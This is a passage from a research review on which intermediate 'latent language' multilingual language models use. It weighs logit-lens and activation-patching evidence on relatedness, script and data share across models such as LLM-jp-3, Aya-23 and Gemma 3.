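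In a "Probabilistic Cascade", a latent language that resembles the source rises first, then one that resembles the target, and finally the target itself. For LLM-jp-3, this predicts Japanese, then English, then French when the model translates from Chinese to French, and English, then Japanese, then Chinese when it translates from French to Chinese. Swallow tended to mix English and Japanese, while LLM-jp-3 tended to favor one at a time.

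The results for LLM-jp-3 count against the hypothesis that share alone determines the latent language. The model's training data has nearly equal shares of English and Japanese, and these shares are fixed whatever text it processes. If the hypothesis were true, English would be as strong when the model translates into Chinese as when it translates into French. The Chinese models, Baichuan2 and ChineseLLaMA2, showed the same pattern with Chinese in place of Japanese, so the effect is not limited to Japanese.

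### What the grid leaves open

English or Japanese is itself the source or target in 12 of the 16 combinations, which makes them weaker evidence. A Japanese word may become more probable simply because the prompt is in Japanese. Two of the other four combinations only involve repeating a word, which leaves French to Chinese and Chinese to French. The ordering is also effectively a contrast between two pairs of languages, since French is hardly closer to Japanese than English is.

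The curves are averages over many words, so they don't establish that any single word passes through one language and then another. Suppose half the words pass only through English, around layer 22, and the other half only through Japanese, around layer 28. The average would show English followed by Japanese, although no word went through both. In the researchers' example of LLM-jp-3 translating the French "préparation" into Chinese, they point out only one latent form, the Japanese 準備. Counting the words that show both peaks would show whether individual words pass through both languages.

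Besides the source and target languages, Zhong and colleagues tracked only English and each model's specialized language. LLM-jp-3 had plenty of data in both English and Japanese, so the result doesn't show how much data a related language needs before it can displace English. The amount may be modest, since Japanese appeared in Swallow's intermediate layers with about 4% of the cumulative training data, although the order of training and the added Japanese vocabulary may have helped. LLM-jp-3 also had almost no Chinese data, with Chinese and Korean together making up about 0.05% of the corpus. With more Chinese data, the model might not have relied on Japanese at all.

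Shared characters are the most serious alternative explanation. Chinese and Japanese have very different grammars, but Japanese has borrowed thousands of Chinese words. The test words never look identical in the two languages, but the difference can be small. The Chinese word for "préparation", 准备, is the Japanese 準備 written in simplified characters. The words for "music", 音乐 in Chinese and 音楽 in Japanese, share their first character.

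This overlap affects the scores because the researchers multiply the probabilities of a word's tokens. Suppose each character of 音楽, the Japanese word for "music", is one token, and a layer gives 音 a probability of 0.6 and then 楽 a probability of 0.4. The Japanese word scores 0.24, but the 0.6 is no evidence for Japanese over Chinese, since the Chinese word also begins with 音. Shared characters can raise the Japanese score in this way, but not the English one.

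The vocabulary could have a similar effect. In the "préparation" example, the model has to write the Chinese character 准 in bytes, whereas the Japanese word 準備 is a single token. A hidden state that represents the Chinese word might be closest to the Japanese token only because the Chinese word has no token of its own.

The French models don't resolve these doubts. In Claire, French had a low probability in the intermediate layers for every combination, while Lucie showed a more balanced mixture of French and English. The overlap between English and French words also makes this comparison less clear. The hypothesis makes no clear prediction for much of this grid either, because English and French are related to each other but not to Chinese or Japanese.

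*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* tracked more languages, using the logit lens on 54 tasks with words in 13 languages. When Aya-23 translated from English to Chinese, Japanese words appeared in layers 20 to 27, but they did not replace English, which remained the strongest language. A Chinese version of Llama-2 also showed some Japanese in this task, even though Llama-2's data was only 0.1% Japanese and the further training was in Chinese. That is too little Japanese data to explain the result, but the characters that Chinese and Japanese share could explain it, and they may also explain the Japanese in Aya-23.

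### Separating relatedness from script

Languages can resemble each other in grammar, vocabulary or script, and one kind of resemblance doesn't guarantee the others. With Russian as the larger language, examples of each combination of family and script are easy to find:

| | Same script as Russian | Different script |
|---|---|---|
| Same family | Ukrainian | Polish |
| Different family | Kazakh | Thai |

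If a relative's grammar and vocabulary matter most, Polish text should produce stronger traces of Russian than Kazakh text in Cyrillic does. If script matters most, the Kazakh text should produce the stronger traces. Zhong and colleagues had no pair of languages that would separate the two explanations. Testing LLM-jp-3 on Korean would be useful because Korean resembles Japanese in grammar and has also borrowed many Chinese words, but has its own alphabet. If Korean text produced stronger traces of Japanese than of English, shared characters could not be the reason.

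Other research suggests that models represent script and language partly separately. In *The Latin Substrate*, Gurgurov, Saji and colleagues (2026) asked models to rewrite Malayalam words in other scripts without translating them. When Llama-2-13B wrote the Malayalam word for "tiger" in Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the logit lens first showed "ka", "adu" and "va", which are pieces of the word in Latin letters. Llama-3.1-8B also produced such fragments in its last ten layers when the target script was Arabic, Telugu, Cyrillic or Greek. Because these fragments aren't English, a probe that treated Latin letters as a sign of English would misclassify them.

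At each layer, the researchers also averaged the hidden states of Hindi and Arabic sentences in their usual scripts and of the same sentences in Latin letters. The difference between the two averages gives a direction. Adding this direction to the hidden states usually switched the output into Latin letters while largely keeping its meaning. This also worked for most of the other languages they tested, including ones written in Cyrillic, Greek and Thai script. The direction therefore separates Latin from other scripts, whatever family a language belongs to.

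Gurgurov and colleagues could barely distinguish the two scripts of one language in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, but could do so almost perfectly in the later layers. If that holds for the Japanese models, the later part of the cascade, where the target's relative becomes more probable, is more likely to reflect script than the earlier part. Shared spelling can have a similar effect between languages that use the same alphabet, as with the cognates in Shani and Basirat's study.

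*What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?* also reports an effect of script and language type, but a very small one. The researchers replaced some words in French and Chinese sentences with words from English, Spanish, Italian, Japanese or Korean. The French-based mixtures shared more of their active neurons than the Chinese-based ones did, even in the Chinese version of Llama-2. The average differences were 0.004 to 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. French shares an alphabet and a language family with three of the five added languages, so this experiment can't separate the effect of alphabet from that of language family either.

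### Russian and English as helpers

*Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* reports training runs that directly varied the share of a large related language, though the researchers measured only performance. They first varied English, training models with 1.1 and 3 billion parameters on 30 languages and raising English's share of the data from 0 to 100% across runs, in steps of ten percentage points.

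In one series, the total stayed at 100 billion tokens, so more English meant less text in the other languages. The models predicted text in those languages about equally well up to about 40% English, then got worse. In another series, the other languages always had 90 billion tokens, and English was added on top. Those models' predictions in the other languages hardly changed, even at 60% English, when the total reached 225 billion tokens. At that share, the first series had only about 40 billion tokens of other text. The models in the first series therefore got worse because they had less text in the other languages, and the added English did little harm.

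The same pair of series could help explain dominance in the intermediate layers. If English became more dominant in both, the likely cause would be its rising share or growing amount. If it became more dominant only when the total was fixed, the shortage of text in other languages would be the better explanation.

The number of languages mattered little for English. With English fixed at 40% of 100 billion tokens, the larger model's average prediction error on English was 2.678 with either 25 or 400 other languages, as long as those languages kept their natural proportions. This is another reason to be cautious about the ranking by number of languages in Schut and colleagues' results.

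The researchers then compared English and Russian as "pivots", meaning large languages that help a model learn smaller ones. They trained the 1.1-billion-parameter model on a set of mostly Slavic languages and a set of languages written in Cyrillic, with English, Russian or an equal mix of both as the pivot. Up to a pivot share of 50%, English and Russian helped about equally. From 60% upward, when the smaller languages had little text of their own, Russian was slightly better. The mix gave the best results overall.

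A related language thus had an advantage over English only when the smaller languages' own data was scarce. The experiment doesn't show whether family or script was responsible, because the two sets share six languages, including Ukrainian, Belarusian and Bulgarian. The English text may also have been more varied and of higher quality, as the researchers suggest, which could have hidden a larger benefit from relatedness.

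If a model processes a language through whichever other language most helps it learn that language, these results suggest that Russian would replace English in the intermediate layers only for languages with very little data. This fits LLM-jp-3, which had almost no Chinese training data and showed Japanese in its intermediate layers when translating into Chinese. But Russian could improve a model's performance in Ukrainian without bringing its Ukrainian hidden states closer to Russian words. Using both pivots also worked better than using one, which gives no reason to expect the model to rely on a single language.

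The paper also argues for relatedness using models trained without any English. These models predicted English better when they had more text from well-resourced languages, which the paper attributes to relatives such as German and French. But the correlation was higher for the Slavic languages (0.85, the highest of any family) than for the Germanic ones (0.81), which include English. The runs raised or lowered the shares of 45 better-resourced languages together, so the correlations can't isolate the effect of any one family.

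### Smaller languages with a large relative

*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on smaller languages. Qian and Scherrer looked for sentences that a model translated well into one language but poorly into another, often a smaller relative. The pairs included Russian and Ukrainian, Swedish and Nynorsk (one of the two written standards of Norwegian), and Hindi and Kashmiri.

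Their main method was activation patching, which copies a hidden state from one run of a model into another. For example, they ran Google's Gemma 3 4B on a prompt to translate from English to Russian and saved the last token's hidden state at one layer. They then ran the model on a prompt to translate from English to Ukrainian and replaced the last token's hidden state at that layer with the saved one. If the output switched to Russian, the copied state carried information about the target language.

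When the copied state came from a prompt that asked for English, the output began to switch to English at around layer 16 of 34, and 68 to 94% of the outputs eventually did so. The switch worked just as well with a state from a different sentence, so at that layer the state carried the language and not the content. Content began to transfer one layer later. Switches between close relatives came much later and rarely worked. At best, 12% of Nynorsk outputs switched to Swedish and 8% of Ukrainian outputs to Russian. The order was the same in all three models:

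| Model | Layers | Switch to English | Transfer of content | Switch between close relatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 32 | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer conclude that the models default to English in their middle layers and settle on a specific target language later. The patching results alone don't show this, because the states that caused the switch came from prompts that asked for English. The logit lens gives separate evidence. When Gemma translated from English to Nynorsk, the probability of common English function words rose from about 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to 3% near the output. Some of this English may come from the source sentence, though. Translating from Danish or German would avoid that problem.

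Languages related to the target hardly appeared in the middle layers. The letters that distinguish Nynorsk from Swedish did not separate until layer 24. Cyrillic letters had a probability of only 5 to 10% up to layer 23, even when the target was Russian, so Russian is unlikely to have mediated Ukrainian in a form the logit lens could decode as Cyrillic. This measure would miss Russian in Latin letters, which the findings on transliteration make a real possibility.

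Switches between related languages may be rare for at least two reasons. The two target languages may have nearly the same representation until late in the computation, or the information that distinguishes them may be in other tokens. The experiment changed only the last token of the prompt, so the later layers could still use the name of the target language and the five worked examples. Neither explanation requires the smaller language to pass through the larger one.

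These results count against the idea that a related language replaces English in ordinary multilingual models. They don't rule out the relatedness hypothesis as Zhong and colleagues first framed it, because that version concerns models with two strong languages. Multilingual data made up only about 8% of Llama 3.1's tokens, according to *What Language(s) Does Aya-23 Think In?*. Russian and Hindi each had at most part of that share, which may have been too little for either to serve as an anchor.

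Kashmiri is a possible exception. When Gemma translated from English to Kashmiri in Devanagari, a language classifier labeled 92% of the outputs as Hindi, even without patching. The model may have produced Hindi, a larger related language with the same script, or the classifier may have mistaken poor Kashmiri for Hindi. In either case, the result concerns only the output, and the model's intermediate layers could still have leaned toward English.

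For Marathi and Hindi, the available results don't identify a latent language. *Indic-TunedLens* (2026) compares the accuracy of the logit lens and a trained lens at every layer of Sarvam-1, a 28-layer model, for ten languages including Marathi, Nepali and Hindi. To test whether relatedness matters, one would count how often Marathi text decodes to Hindi words, leaving out the many words that the two languages spell alike.

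*Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (Martins and Dunn, 2026) studied Spanish and Portuguese in Llama 3.2 1B, a 16-layer model. Martins and Dunn collected 70 sentences that could belong to either language, such as "Este documento será publicado esta semana" ("This document will be published this week"). At each layer, they measured the distance from each sentence's average hidden state to the centers of the Spanish, Portuguese and French sentences in a large parallel corpus.

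The researchers conclude that the model treats ambiguous sentences as closer to Spanish. A clearly Portuguese context moved these sentences more than a Spanish one did, as expected if they started nearer to Spanish. But the evidence for a Spanish default is weak, because the published distances don't support it consistently. In layer 8, 77% of the ambiguous sentences were closest to the Portuguese center. In the last layer, 68% were closest to the French center, but so were 97% of the clearly Portuguese sentences, so the centers are unreliable there.

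Martins and Dunn also trained a classifier at every layer to recognize about 200 languages. Its F-score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, was between 0.84 and 0.89 for Galician across all layers, compared with 0.93 to 0.97 for Spanish and Portuguese. Asturian, another small relative of Spanish, scored about the same as Galician. Galician therefore remains distinguishable from its larger relatives at every layer, although it is not one of the model's eight officially supported languages. Hindi scored lower, at 0.74 to 0.77, because the classifier confused it with other languages written in Devanagari.

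These scores don't show which language's words lie closest to the Galician hidden states, so they don't identify the anchor language. Apertus would be a good model for a direct test, because Bayazit and colleagues found pivots to languages other than English in it. If those languages were usually related to the prompt's language, that would support the relatedness hypothesis. But they need not be, as the matches between Czech and Icelandic in BLOOM showed.
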